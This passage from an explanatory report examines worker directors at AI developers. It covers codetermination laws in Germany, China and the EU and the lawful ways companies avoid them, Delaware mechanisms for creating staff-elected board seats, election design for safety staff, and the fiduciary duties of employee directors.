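| SAP | Germany, SE | More than 100,000 | Yes, half of the supervisory board |
| Zhipu | China, joint-stock company listed in Hong Kong | Nearly 900 | Yes, unless it has supervisors elected by staff |
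| iFlytek | China, joint-stock company listed in Shenzhen | More than 10,000 | Yes |
| Alibaba | Cayman Islands | More than 100,000 | Not on the parent's board |
| Baidu | Cayman Islands | Tens of thousands | Not on the parent's board |
| DeepMind's British company | United Kingdom, private limited company | More than 1,000 | No |

Mistral, the best-known European developer of general-purpose models, is exempt from the French requirement because it is an SAS, and it would remain exempt even with 10,000 employees. French law does let works council delegates in such companies attend meetings of a governing body, where they can speak but not vote. An SAS cannot list its shares on a regulated stock exchange, so to go public Mistral would have to change its legal form or list through another company. If it became an SA with more than 1,000 permanent employees in France, it would need at least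 one worker director.

Aleph Alpha, which develops models for governments and businesses, has a legal form covered by Germany's worker-director rules but is below the 500-employee threshold. The translation company DeepL is well above that threshold, but it is an SE (European Company), a type of public company created by EU law. The German thresholds do not apply directly to SEs, so DeepL's present headcount is not enough to determine whether it must have worker directors.

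SAP, which makes business software and builds AI into it, is also an SE, but its staff hold nine of the 18 seats on the supervisory board. Before it became an SE in 2014, it was a German stock corporation with equal representation, and it had to keep that level. SAP is probably the best European example of a large software company in which worker directors oversee decisions about AI, though it is not a frontier AI developer.

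In China, iFlytek is the clearest example of an AI developer that must have an employee director. It develops the Spark family of language models, has far more than 300 employees and can no longer use a board of supervisors to satisfy the law. Zhipu, which develops the GLM models and listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, also has more than 300 employees. But the mainland regulator's deadline does not apply to companies listed only in Hong Kong, so Zhipu could satisfy the law with employee supervisors instead.

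A Chinese company's annual report identifies its worker director by the title 职工代表董事, "employee representative director". The company normally announces the appointment separately, because shareholders do not vote on it. The person's other job is also worth checking, because many mainland-listed companies filled the new seat with a sitting director, often a senior manager, who resigned and was then voted back onto the board by the employee congress. Such a person is formally a worker director, but may be no more independent of management than an inside director.

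Alibaba and Baidu run most of their business in China but have parent companies in the Cayman Islands, where the law does not require worker directors. Their larger Chinese subsidiaries may have to comply with the 300-employee rule. An employee on the board of one of these subsidiaries could question how it treats its staff, but the parent would still set the group's AI strategy.

DeepMind's British company exceeds the employee threshold at which several other countries require worker directors. The UK Code does not apply because the company has no listed shares and belongs to Alphabet. As a large British company, it must describe in its annual report how its directors engaged with employees, but a staff survey or a series of meetings could count as engagement. The London staff who voted for a union therefore cannot use British law to claim a board seat at DeepMind or Alphabet.

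### How companies lawfully avoid worker directors

The simplest way to avoid Germany's worker-director requirement is to use a foreign company. The requirement does not apply to a Dutch or American company, even if its head office is in Germany. In 2021 the Hans Böckler Foundation, which is close to the German unions, published a draft law that would cover such companies, but Germany has not enacted it.

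A company can also become an SE (a European company) before it reaches a threshold. EU law does not set a fixed share of seats for worker directors in an SE. *Unionsrechtliche Vorgaben zur Unternehmensmitbestimmung* (2026), a paper by the German Bundestag's EU law specialists, explains that the founding companies negotiate with a special body that represents their employees. The two sides may agree on a number of seats, or the employees' body may decide by a two-thirds majority not to negotiate. If time runs out without a deal, fallback rules apply.

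The fallback rules are meant only to preserve rights that employees already had. If a German stock corporation (AG) with 450 employees becomes an SE, there are normally no worker directors to preserve, and the company can then grow to 5,000 employees without crossing a threshold that would require them. German lawyers call this the freezing effect. An ordinary AG that grew as much would have to give its employees half the seats on its supervisory board.

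The timing matters for AI developers because a start-up can grow from 100 to 2,000 employees within a few years. Its founders can choose the SE while the staff are few and have little reason to think about board seats. By the time the company trains powerful models, employees may be able to get a seat only by persuading the company to renegotiate.

Becoming an SE later is a less effective way to avoid German rules on worker directors. After SAP converted, its agreement with employee representatives allowed it to shrink the supervisory board to 12 members. Staff would still have had six seats, but there would have been no separate election for the union representatives. Two unions sued, and in October 2022 the Court of Justice ruled that the separate election was a core part of the German system and that a company could not drop it by converting.

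A shelf SE makes avoidance easier still. Its founders register it without any employees, so there is nobody to negotiate with, and it later buys companies that do have employees. The leading case concerns a holding company in the Olympus group, registered in England in 2013. It took over a German company in which employees held a third of the supervisory board's seats. The employees lost those seats when the German company then became a limited partnership.

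The Court of Justice decided in May 2024 that the SE did not have to hold the missing negotiations after acquiring companies with employees. Germany's Federal Labour Court had argued for such a duty but followed the ruling that November. Ehrhard and Haas (2026) write in *Bundesregierung will „Umgehung“ der Mitbestimmung durch Vorrats-SE beenden* that a company now has to hold the missed negotiations only if its structure is an abuse of the law. They add that companies choose the SE form for other reasons too, such as its European image and the freedom to have one board instead of two.

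Companies can also avoid having worker directors by using a limited partnership. German law does not normally require them in a partnership itself, although it can count the partnership's employees towards a GmbH or AG that runs it as general partner. This rule does not apply if the general partner is an SE or a foreign company. Ehrhard and Haas of the advisory firm PwC mention the partnership as an alternative for companies worried about SE reform.

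Moving to another EU country is a less reliable way to avoid having worker directors. A company that converts into a foreign legal form takes on the rules of its new country, but it has to negotiate with its employees if their existing rights would shrink. It may also have to negotiate once its workforce reaches four fifths of the old country's threshold. Germany's threshold is 500 employees, so a developer there would have to move before it has 400 to avoid this second condition.

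Estimates of avoidance vary. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste cite a 2024 study by Sebastian Sick of the Hans Böckler Foundation, which found that only 61% of companies with more than 2,000 employees in Germany had a supervisory board with equal representation. Among SEs of that size, the share was one in six. Part of the shortfall is unlawful, because some companies ignore the rules. Viotto, whom the research service also cites, estimates that avoidance leaves 1.4 million employees without equal representation.

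Commentators disagree about whether companies that do this are abusing the law. Some German lawyers argue that European legislators knowingly accepted the freezing effect when they created the SE, and that companies are entitled to rely on it. Sick and the unions reply that a rule is hardly compulsory if a company can avoid it by completing the right paperwork at the right time. Both sides can cite the SE directive, which strongly protects existing seats but has few provisions on seats that employees would have gained later.

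On 2 July 2026 the German government promised to stop companies from using shelf SEs to get around codetermination. Ehrhard and Haas reported in mid-August that there was still no bill. They doubt that Germany can solve the problem alone, because EU law largely determines employees' rights in an SE. A narrow reform might also push companies towards partnerships.

### The EU Inc. proposal

The dispute has grown since the European Commission proposed the EU Inc. in March 2026. The Commission's *Vorschlag für eine Verordnung des Europäischen Parlaments und des Rates* (2026) would let founders choose a single EU-wide company form instead of a national one. They could register online within 48 hours, for no more than €100 and without minimum capital. That would suit AI start-ups, which often need investors and staff from several countries at once.

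Under the proposal, an EU Inc. would follow the rules on worker directors of the country where it has its registered office, even if its managers and researchers work elsewhere. A developer could register in a country without worker directors and hire 2,500 people in Berlin, and they would have no seats on its board.

The Wissenschaftliche Dienste, the German parliament's research service, describe this risk in a May 2026 analysis. *Co-Determination Under Pressure* presented the analysis as a warning from the parliament's experts that avoidance already affected more than 2.4 million employees. The analysis does not contain that figure, and the research service does not speak for the parliament. Its criticism of the EU Inc., including the fear that companies will use the new form to avoid equal representation much as they have used the SE, comes mostly from the unions and other critics it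 cites.

The German union federation DGB (2026) wants the regulation to protect worker directors throughout the EU, because national law cannot stop schemes that use European company forms. The DGB would restrict the EU Inc. to start-ups and growing companies and require the registered office and head office to be in the same country. An AI developer run from Berlin would then have to follow German rules, though it could still move its head office.

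The German employers' association BDA prefers the Commission's version. Its *Stellungnahme zum Kommissionsvorschlag für eine EU Inc.-Verordnung* (2026) argues that counting employees in other countries, as the German government had suggested, would create uncertainty and slow down growing companies. A developer with laboratories in four countries would find one set of rules simpler to follow. But the law already makes companies track their staff in each country for tax and social insurance, so the counting itself should not be a great burden.

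National governments, voting in the Council of the EU, took a middle course. The Council's position, adopted on 23 October and announced in *EU Inc* (2026), kept the registered-office rule but added a mechanism that each country could choose to apply. The law firm Matheson describes the mechanism in its own *EU Inc* (2026). If an EU Inc. has a branch in another country and passes that country's threshold for worker directors, it would have until the end of the following financial year to amend its articles to give employees the required rights or move the branch's employees into a new EU Inc. subsidiary in that country.

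The second option would weaken the protection considerably. Suppose Germany adopted the mechanism and a developer registered in Ireland had 2,500 employees at a branch in Berlin. The company could move them to a German subsidiary, where they would hold half the seats on a supervisory board. The Irish parent's board could still decide which models to train and when to release them. The staff would gain a say over the laboratory's jobs and budget, but not necessarily over the risks of its work.

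Euronews' *What worker guarantees do unions demand to unblock EU Inc?* (2026) reported at the end of October that unions did not accept the Commission's assurance that labour law would be "unaffected". In the European Parliament, the lead negotiator René Repasi, a Social Democrat, proposed a compromise, but two groups on the right rejected it. According to *EU Inc-ը կարող է բաց թողնել 2026 թվականի վերջնաժամկետը* (2026), from the Armenian news site mitk.am, this was the third failure to agree on workers' rights and forced the responsible committee to postpone its vote. Repasi said that the EU would clearly miss its target to finish negotiations by the end of the year.

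A similar dispute helped defeat the European private company, which the Commission proposed in 2008. Unions and the Parliament demanded limits on its size and stricter rules on codetermination, and the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2014 (Meyer, Erdmann and Hoffmann 2025). The EU Inc. has stronger political support, but the Council wants 21 months between the law's entry into force and its application. Even if Parliament and the Council reached a deal early in 2027, founders probably could not register an EU Inc. before late 2028. Until then, an AI start-up that wants a European legal form without German worker directors can use the SE.

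## Creating a seat by choice: legal routes, elections and number of seats

No law requires an American AI developer to give its staff a board seat, but a developer can choose to. Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are both Delaware corporations, and Delaware law lets a company design much of its board in its charter, the founding document it files with the state. Adding a staff seat to the charter is fairly easy, but it is harder to prevent managers or a large shareholder from taking the seat back if the worker director votes against them.

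### A share that elects a director

Stockholders elect a Delaware corporation's directors. A charter can extend the vote to people who hold the company's debt, but Delaware law has no similar provision for employees. Employees who want to elect a director themselves therefore need stock, though a single share is enough.

The company can create a new class of stock whose only right is to elect and remove one or more directors, and issue one share of it to a trust whose rules require the trustees to vote for the winner of the staff ballot. Creating the class requires a charter amendment, which the board must propose and stockholders must approve, normally by a majority of all outstanding votes, not just those cast.

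Anthropic has built something very similar for another purpose. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust holds the only share of Class T stock. According to Anthropic's registration statement, that share generally lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the board, but carries no vote on general stockholder matters and no economic rights. Lichtenberg adds that the share has no expiry date. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the original design, in which the trustees could elect a gradually increasing number of directors. A company wary of worker directors could likewise start with one seat and add a second after a few years.

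Class T would need changes to suit a staff seat. Anthropic's trustees use their own judgement, but the trustees of a staff share should have no discretion, so that the staff choose the director. The terms should also be public. In October 2026 loops complained that outsiders could not read Anthropic's trust agreement, or a separate voting agreement that might bind the trust to appoint directors in certain ways. A deadline for filling vacancies would help too. Jay Kreps left one of the trust's seats in May 2026, and five months later the trust had not replaced him.

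The OpenAI Foundation's rights are broader. It owned about 26% of the for-profit company when the restructuring closed in October 2025, but its special voting rights let it appoint every director. The Foundation can also dismiss directors, but so can others. A staff trust with the same terms for one seat could therefore choose its director but couldn't prevent others from removing that person.

OpenAI's arrangement has a protection that a staff trust would lack. Because the Foundation is a charity, the attorneys general of Delaware and California could set conditions for letting the restructuring go ahead. These included the nonprofit's continued control, so OpenAI would have trouble removing that control without their agreement. A trust that only carries out a staff vote would probably have to go to court itself to defend its share.

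### Closing the loopholes

The staff's share could lose its value through a charter amendment, a merger or an enlarged board. Delaware law gives the holders of a class a separate vote on any charter amendment that would damage the class's special rights. But a merger can cancel the same rights without a class vote, unless the charter expressly requires one. The charter should also cap the number of directors. Otherwise the company could enlarge the board from nine members to 15, which would reduce one worker director's vote from a ninth of the total to a fifteenth.

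If a separate class of stock elects a director, only that class can remove the director without cause. All stockholders voting together can still remove the director for cause, which generally means serious misconduct. For example, a controlling shareholder might claim that a worker director leaked confidential papers, and a court might have to decide whether that was true.

A staff share should also be at least as hard to abolish as Anthropic's Class T share, and abolishing it should require the staff's agreement in a ballot. Before Anthropic's listing, converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the consent of the trust and a large majority of several share classes, according to loops, who nevertheless presumed that the trust agreement allowed most stockholders to dissolve the trust. Mowshowitz reads the terms of the listing as allowing the founders and employees together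 to overrule the trust.

### Four weaker routes

Instead of changing its charter, a company can adopt a nomination policy, under which the board promises to nominate whoever the staff elect. Stockholders then vote on that person as on any other candidate. The board can drop the policy at any meeting. A much weaker proposal at Alphabet, which would only have put employees on the initial list of candidates, won less than 3% of the votes.

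The effect of a nomination policy depends on who chooses the candidates. Anthropic's nominating committee includes Daniela Amodei, the company's president. As The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) explains, Nasdaq does not require the committee to be independent, because the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company". An employee who wanted a board seat in order to question management would need the approval of a committee that includes a top manager.

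A contract with a union is harder to revoke, because the company cannot cancel it alone before it expires. However, the company can promise only to nominate the union's candidate and recommend that stockholders elect them, because it cannot promise how they will vote. If a founder or parent company controls the votes, the union should get that stockholder to sign as well, since Delaware courts enforce agreements between stockholders about how they will vote. United Airlines' unions went further in the 1990s and obtained special classes of shares that elected directors.

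Few AI developers have a union to sign such a contract, and a company cannot safely set up a substitute. Palladino (2021) warns in *Economic Democracy at Work* that any plan for worker directors in the US must take account of the labour-law ban on employer-dominated organisations. The ban covers even informal committees if employees use them to deal with managers about pay or working conditions. A ballot held every few years is probably safe, but a permanent, company-funded staff council that takes pay complaints to managers between elections might not be.

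High-vote employee stock, such as Ginkgo Bioworks' shares with ten votes each, gives staff influence as owners. If all other shares carry one vote, employees hold most of the votes once their high-vote stock exceeds one eleventh of the company's shares, or about 9%.

The Collective Intelligence Project treats Ginkgo's employees as one group when it predicts that they will gain control of the board. Founders who still work at a company are employees too, and they usually own far more stock than anyone they hire. They could win every election even if most of the staff voted against them. The company cannot easily revoke the extra votes attached to high-vote stock, but that stock normally turns into ordinary stock when its owner sells it. Employees who sell shares because they need money for a house therefore lose the extra votes too.

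Anthropic's Class E employee stock avoids the second problem, because it has no economic value to sell. The company could adapt it by letting the class elect one director and giving each employee one vote, instead of tying votes to the shares an employee has pledged to charity. The class would also have to last longer, since it now expires when the founders' special share does.

An observer seat is the easiest kind to grant and to take away. An observer may attend board meetings but has no vote and normally owes no director's duties, and the board can ask them to leave whenever it wants privacy. Microsoft held an observer seat at OpenAI after Altman's return in 2023 and gave it up in July 2024. A year with an observer could be a useful trial for a board that has never worked with an employee representative, provided the company commits in writing to a date for the first election.

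| Route | Who can revoke it | Does it survive a stock-market listing? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Special share in a staff trust | Stockholders, with the trust's consent if the charter requires it | Yes, if the company creates it before listing and the charter keeps it |
| Nomination policy | The board, at any time | Yes, but new stockholders can reject the candidate |
| Contract with a union | Both sides by agreement, or either side when it expires | Only if the contract does not end at listing |
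| High-vote employee stock | Stockholders, normally with a separate vote of the class; employees lose it by selling | Yes, if it exists before listing |
| Observer seat | The board, or whoever the contract allows | Often not, because such contracts commonly end at listing |

### What changes when a company lists its shares

The best time to create a staff share is before the company sells stock to the public. Nasdaq does not let a listed company unfairly reduce its existing public shareholders' voting rights, for instance by issuing new shares with extra votes, but it lets companies keep unequal voting structures that were in place at listing. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that it had closed its public offering, and the trust's Class T share and the founders' Class F share both remained in place.

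Anthropic has therefore missed the easiest moment to add a worker director. It has no unclaimed seats, because the trust and the founders can between them elect every director (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). The simplest way to do so now would be for the trust to run a staff ballot for one of its four seats. The seven founders could also use their 50.1% of the votes to elect the staff's candidate to one of the other three.

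A promise from the founders might not last. Their special share ends after their voting company has included fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. Libnanews' *Anthropic*, a summary of the final prospectus, describes a further 450 days before the company takes the share back. Ordinary stockholders would then elect the directors whom the trust does not choose, and the founders' promise would not bind them.

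Listing rules also limit the number of worker directors. Nasdaq requires a majority of a company's directors to be independent, except at controlled companies, and a current employee never counts as independent. On a board of nine, at least five directors must therefore come from outside the workforce. If the chief executive takes one of the remaining four seats, other employees can hold at most three. A union official who has never worked for the company might count as independent, which would allow more than three worker directors.

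### Deciding who votes

Everyone on the payroll should normally have one vote, whatever their hours or pay. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to Mowshowitz, so counting the votes is not difficult. The disputes are about whether to include people whose place in the workforce is unclear.

Some contractors do the same work as employees, for the same manager. Palladino counts people as workers if the company controls their work but has misclassified them as independent contractors. She also warns that a legal threshold based on the number of employees could encourage companies to use more contractors. Limiting the vote to employees could have the same effect, because a company could remove a troublesome team from the electorate by outsourcing it. A simple remedy is to give a vote to anyone who has worked mainly for the developer, under its direction,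 for six months. Company lawyers may resist this, since a court could treat the vote as evidence that the contractors are employees.

Data workers, who label examples and rate models' answers, are harder to include. Most work for outside suppliers, so the developer may not have their names. They can also outnumber the developer's own staff. If a company with 3,000 employees gave equal votes to 10,000 data workers, the data workers would choose every director, and their most urgent concern would probably be what the supplier pays them. They have a strong claim to be heard, but a separate seat or a formal right to put complaints to the board would suit them better than a common ballot.

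*Codetermination's Moment of Truth* (Dammann, 2024) argues that there is no single right answer on whether overseas staff should vote for worker directors. Including them would improve the flow of information from the workforce to management. It could also protect American workers, because a company would gain less from moving jobs abroad if staff there could vote too. If only direct employees could vote, a company could evade the rule by hiring through foreign subsidiaries. But a larger and more varied electorate would increase many of the costs of codetermination. Some costs would stay the same whoever votes, such as those of the rules needed to stop a board from excluding worker directors from its committees.

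Dammann concludes that whether employees abroad should vote depends partly on values, because some of the costs and benefits can't be measured on a common scale. He notes that Coca-Cola, General Electric and Oracle employ more people abroad than in the United States, so the decision could determine which group holds the majority. By Dammann's account, *Lifting Labor's Voice* (Strine, Kovvali and Williams, 2022) would limit the vote to employees in the United States.

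An AI developer that wants its board to hear about safety has a strong reason to include overseas staff, because a research team in London may run the tests that the directors need to know about. A company that creates a seat voluntarily can include these staff without waiting for Congress, and can also let its subsidiaries' employees vote.

Managers should usually be allowed to vote, because many senior researchers at AI companies supervise a few people and a ban would exclude some of the best-informed staff. Executives who report directly to the chief executive should not vote, because they already have the board's attention and have power over the other voters' careers.

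### Candidates, ballots and terms

A candidate should have worked at the company for perhaps a year and collected signatures from about 50 colleagues. Top executives should not be able to stand. The existing board should be able to veto a candidate only for a specific legal reason, such as the American competition law that generally prevents one person from sitting on the boards of two large competitors. If the board could reject people as unsuitable, it could keep doing so until the staff proposed somebody managers liked.

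An outside firm should run a secret online ballot. AI companies usually own their employees' laptops and run the network, so employees have good reason to ask whether their employer can see how they voted. They should be able to vote from a personal device, and the outside firm should publish totals only for large groups. Strine and colleagues also list the conduct and cost of campaigns among the questions an American system would have to settle. Giving candidates equal space on the company's internal message boards, and barring candidates and managers from spending money on the campaign, would keep costs low.

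With one seat to fill, voters can rank the candidates. The candidate with the fewest votes drops out and those votes move to each voter's next choice, until somebody has a majority. With two or more seats, a proportional form of ranked voting lets a sizeable minority win one of them. This works only if the company fills all the seats in the same election. If it holds an election for one seat this year and another next year, the same majority can win both.

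Delaware companies usually elect directors every year, but a charter can set a different term for directors elected by a separate class. A two-year term is a reasonable compromise, because a new director needs time to learn the work but knowledge of AI goes out of date quickly. A limit of two or three terms would stop a director from making a career of the seat.

The staff should be able to recall a director, but not easily. A petition from a quarter of the voters could trigger a ballot, and if a majority voted for removal, the trust would use its share to remove the director. If the threshold were much lower, a director might face a recall after every unpopular decision and start to vote as the loudest colleagues wished, despite owing their duties to the company.

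### Protecting and equipping the director

Most American employers can dismiss someone without giving a reason. The chief executive must not be able to use that power to remove a director. A common drafting mistake would be to require the worker director to remain an employee, because dismissal from the job would then also end the board seat. The charter should require the director to be an employee only on the day of the election.

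The director also needs a contract that protects their job. It could allow dismissal only for serious misconduct and have an outside arbitrator decide disputed cases. The protection should continue for a year or two after the term ends, because otherwise a manager could wait until then to dismiss the director. Pay rises and promotions are harder to protect, but the company can guarantee the director at least the average rise that colleagues at the same level receive.

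Board work at a large company can easily take 200 hours a year, or five working weeks. The director's team should get a temporary replacement for those hours. Otherwise colleagues will do the extra work, and the director will feel pressure to skip the reading. New directors also need training in company accounts, directors' duties and the rules on trading shares.

Strine and colleagues stress that board seats in countries such as Germany are the top level of a larger system, in which works councils and unions support the worker directors. An American worker director would usually have no such support. A budget for an independent lawyer or accountant would replace a small part of that support. The budget must not require approval from the managers whose figures the adviser will check.

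Most staff at AI companies own stock, and an employee director should be able to keep theirs. A rule that forced candidates to sell would exclude nearly everyone with long experience. Large holdings can create a conflict of interest, so the company should tell voters roughly how much stock each candidate holds. Directors of listed American companies also have to report their trades publicly, normally within two business days. Some employees will not want colleagues to know when they sell, so candidates should be told about this requirement before they stand.

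Extra pay for board work should be modest and in cash. New stock for serving as a director would give the worker director a larger stake in the share price than the people who elected them have. German unions expect members who serve as worker directors to give most of their board fees to a foundation, which discourages people from seeking the seat for the money.

### Whether safety staff can win a seat

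Suppose a developer has 3,000 employees, 240 of whom (8%) work on safety. All 3,000 vote, and only the safety staff rank the safety candidate first. Under proportional ranked voting, a group is certain to win one of *s* seats if it has more than 1/(*s* + 1) of the votes.

In an election for two seats, a candidate with more than a third of the votes is certain to win one, because three candidates cannot all have more than a third. By the same reasoning, a candidate for a single seat needs more than half the votes to be certain of winning.

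| Seats that staff fill together | Votes that guarantee one seat | Votes that safety staff need from colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,501 | 1,261 |
| 2 | 1,001 | 761 |
| 3 | 751 | 511 |
| 5 | 501 | 261 |
| 11 | 251 | 11 |
| 12 | 231 | None |

The safety staff could not be sure of winning a seat on their own votes unless the workforce elected at least 12 directors, which is more than the entire board of many companies. Their candidate can still win when there are fewer seats, but only with votes from other departments. If there are two seats, the candidate needs votes from about 28% of the 2,760 employees who do not work on safety. Those votes need not be first choices, because the count can transfer votes from eliminated candidates.

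Turnout can help a committed minority. If all the safety staff vote but only half of their colleagues do, the safety staff have almost 15% of the 1,620 votes, which could guarantee them one of six seats. Even six seats is far more than any American developer is likely to offer.

The alternative is a reserved constituency, in which only the 240 safety employees vote for one of the seats. This guarantees a director whom safety staff trust. But if the other 2,760 employees also elect one director, each safety employee's vote has 11.5 times the weight of any other employee's. That is hard to defend if the seats are meant to give employees a democratic voice, though it matters less if they are meant to inform the board.

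Someone also has to decide who counts as safety staff. Managers could move product engineers into the department before an election, rename a team to take away its votes, or abolish the constituency. In May 2024, OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team, which worked on controlling future systems much smarter than people, less than a year after announcing it. A group of 240 people may also have only one or two senior managers, who could pressure voters more easily. Once there is a safety director, other directors may feel that safety is no longer their job.

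It would probably be better to let safety staff nominate the candidates for one seat and have the whole workforce elect one of them. The winner would know about safety and would also need votes from engineers and salespeople. An outside body, such as the firm that runs the ballot, could keep the list of safety staff and close it to changes six months before the vote. Managers could still reshape the department to influence the nominations, but they would have to plan further ahead.

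### How often a worker director's vote matters

One director on a board of nine has 11% of the votes, but their chance of deciding the outcome can be higher or lower than that, depending on how the others vote. If each of the other eight directors votes by tossing a coin, they split four against four in 70 of the 256 possible combinations, so the ninth director decides the outcome 27% of the time.

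Two worker directors who always vote together decide the result whenever the other seven directors split four to three in either direction. This happens in 70 of the 128 ways the seven can vote, or 55%. Adding a second seat therefore doubles the chance of deciding a vote, as long as the two worker directors agree.

In practice, directors read the same papers, and most of them usually support the managers' proposals. The last column of the table assumes that each of the other directors independently backs the managers 80% of the time, rather than half the time.

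| Worker directors who vote together, on a board of nine | Share of votes | Decisive if others vote at random | Decisive if others back managers 80% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 11% | 27% | 5% |
| 2 | 22% | 55% | 14% |
| 3 | 33% | 78% | 34% |
| 4 | 44% | 94% | 67% |
| 5 | 56% | 100% | 100% |

A single worker director's influence falls from 27% to 5%. The influence of a group of four falls less sharply, from 94% to 67%, because the group needs only one ally to win. These figures leave out persuasion, which is the main way a lone director has an effect. For example, a director who tells the board that a safety test failed may change five votes, even if their own vote never breaks a tie.

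A controlling shareholder can reduce the figures to zero. If the shareholder chooses five of the nine directors and all five vote as the shareholder wishes, the other four can never change the outcome. This can happen without explicit orders if the five share the shareholder's views or want to be reappointed.

The power to remove directors has a similar effect, even when a board looks evenly divided. If a worker director cast the deciding vote against a model's release, the shareholder could replace one of the other directors who voted against it and call another vote. The staff's share protects only their own director from removal. At OpenAI, the Foundation can replace the company's directors at any time, so a worker director's deciding vote would stand only as long as the Foundation accepted the result.

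At Anthropic, a worker director's influence would depend on which seat they held. If the trust's four directors always voted together, a worker director in one of the other three seats would never change a result. A worker director in one of the trust's four seats would cast the deciding vote whenever the trust's other three directors disagreed with the three whom stockholders elect.

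## Whom a worker director must serve under the law

In Delaware, Britain and Germany, worker directors elected by staff owe the company the same duties as other directors and owe the staff no special legal duty, so the staff cannot tell them how to vote. The main legal difference between these places is how far the interests of employees and the public count as part of the company's interest. Ordinary Delaware corporations and public benefit corporations such as Anthropic also differ on this.

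### Directors elected by one group in Delaware

Worker directors are so rare in the United States that the most useful precedents concern directors whom investors chose. In *Phillips v. Insituform* (1987), Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears most of the state's company disputes, held that directors elected by the holders of a special class of stock owe "fidelity to the corporation and all of its shareholders" and have no special duty to the holders who elected them.

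Directors followed this rule in a 2010 takeover battle. Air Products wanted to buy Airgas, whose board had blocked the bid with a poison pill, a device that makes a hostile takeover ruinously expensive. Airgas shareholders elected three directors whom Air Products had nominated. As Morris James' *Directors Designated By Investors Owe Fiduciary Duties to the Company* (2011) recounts, the three hired their own advisers, concluded that the offer was too low and voted to keep the pill. The law firm considers that they acted consistently with Delaware law in voting against the company that had nominated them.

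The court applied the rule again in *Guilbeau v. Footprint*, which the Delaware Courts published in April 2026. Holders of Footprint's Class A stock had their own director. In 2023 the company's main backers arranged a $500 million share issue that ranked the Class A holders near last for the proceeds of a sale. If the company later sold for $1.2 billion, every other class would recover its full investment, while the Class A holders would recover 4% of theirs. A revised agreement also abolished their director's seat. They sued, arguing that the original agreement implicitly required their director to serve them and to vote against deals that would hurt them.

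The court disagreed. The agreement did not mention the director's duties, so the ordinary law applied, and under that law a director serves the stockholders as a whole. The court also doubted that the parties would have agreed to the duty the investors wanted, because the director could then be bound by contract to vote one way and by the duty of loyalty to vote the other, and would have to breach one of them. An AI developer that signed a contract obliging its worker director to vote as the staff wished would create the same problem.

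*Guilbeau* also cites a 1994 American Bar Association guide that lists directors elected at a union's request among those who must use their own judgement for the benefit of the corporation and all its shareholders.

Directors who favour the people who chose them may have to justify themselves in court. *In re Trados Incorporated Shareholder Litigation* (Laster, 2013) is a ruling on the sale of a translation software company. Venture capital firms had put directors on its board and held preferred stock, which entitled them to the first $57.9 million from a sale. In 2005 the board sold the company for $60 million. Managers took $7.8 million under a bonus plan, the preferred stockholders received $52.2 million, and the common stockholders got nothing.

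Laster, a judge of the Court of Chancery, found that six of the seven directors had a personal interest in the sale or were not independent. The directors therefore had to prove that the sale was entirely fair, the strictest test in Delaware company law. They had not followed a fair process and the common stockholders received nothing, but the directors won because the common stock had been worth nothing before the sale.

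Three of those directors owed duties to venture capital funds as well as to the company. A union official on an AI developer's board would be in a similar position, because American law makes union officers fiduciaries of their members, which means they must put the members' interests ahead of their own. An engineer elected by colleagues normally owes them no such duty. This is a good reason to prefer candidates who hold no union office, although a union official may be better at standing up to managers.

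The duty of loyalty requires directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation to seek to increase its long-term value for its stockholders. Laster explains that directors may consider other groups only as a means to that end. A worker director could therefore oppose redundancies because the company would lose people it needs, but not simply because losing their jobs would be hard on the workers. Electing the director through a special staff share would not change this.

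In practice, directors have more freedom than this suggests. Unless a director has a conflict of interest, courts usually apply the business judgment rule, which presumes that the director acted honestly and on good information. A court then asks only whether the decision was a rational way to advance the company's objectives. Almost any decision to treat staff well or test a model longer can meet that standard, since unhappy researchers may resign and unsafe products may lead to lawsuits.

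### Balancing duties at a public benefit corporation

Section 365 of Delaware's corporation statute requires directors of a public benefit corporation to balance stockholders' returns, the company's public benefit and the interests of the people the company affects. Those people clearly include employees and members of the public whom a dangerous model could harm. A worker director at Anthropic could therefore argue for delaying a model because it might hurt people, even if the company would never pay for the damage.

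Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* does not specify how much weight directors must give each interest. It protects any director whose decision is informed and disinterested, unless it is one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Two boards with similar models could therefore both act lawfully if one postponed its release for six months to protect the public and the other released its model next week to keep its lead over competitors.

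Owning stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in a balancing decision, unless it would at an ordinary corporation. Depending on the company for a job sometimes creates a conflict. Troutman's *Delaware Court of Chancery Addresses Cram-Down Financing and Fiduciary Duties* (2026) reports that the court in the Footprint dispute treated an officer-director as conflicted because his employment depended on the financing. An engineer's job seldom depends on the release date of one model, but it might depend on a vote to close their department.

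The Court of Chancery considered the balancing duty in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park* in July 2026. MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation that helps international students pay for their education, was short of cash. Its board let two lenders exchange debt for stock, which raised their combined stake from 25% to nearly 85% and left the other stockholders with very little. Those stockholders complained that a committee of directors had not pursued alternatives that would have brought them more money.

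The court dismissed the plaintiffs' claims. When an ordinary Delaware corporation sells control, its directors must try to get the best value reasonably available for stockholders. Wachtell Lipton (2026) explains that directors of a public benefit corporation don't have this duty, because they must balance other interests too. The committee was disinterested, had independent advisers and had considered alternatives, so the statute protected its decision.

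By the same reasoning, a worker director at Anthropic could support a lower bid for the company from a buyer with better safety practices. But the limits of this freedom are still unclear. According to Reed Smith's *Decision of First Impression*, the court suggested that it might examine such sales more closely than everyday decisions, under a test it called "PBC enhanced scrutiny", but did not explain how the test would work. Wachtell Lipton advises directors to keep a clear record that they considered each relevant interest. This is particularly good advice for worker directors, because others may suspect them of considering only workers' interests.

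Directors are free to weigh public safety, but the statute gives affected people no claim against them, so neither an employee nor a victim of a dangerous model can sue because the board struck the wrong balance. Only stockholders with a substantial holding can sue. At a private company, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares. At OpenAI's valuation of $500 billion in October 2025, that would have been $10 billion of stock.

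At a listed company, plaintiffs must together own 2% of the stock or $2 million of it, whichever is less. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 in November 2026, and at that price about 18,000 shares would be enough. A few long-serving employees could probably reach this threshold together, but they would be suing as shareholders. They would also have to meet the usual conditions for suing on a company's behalf, such as having owned stock when the board made its decision.

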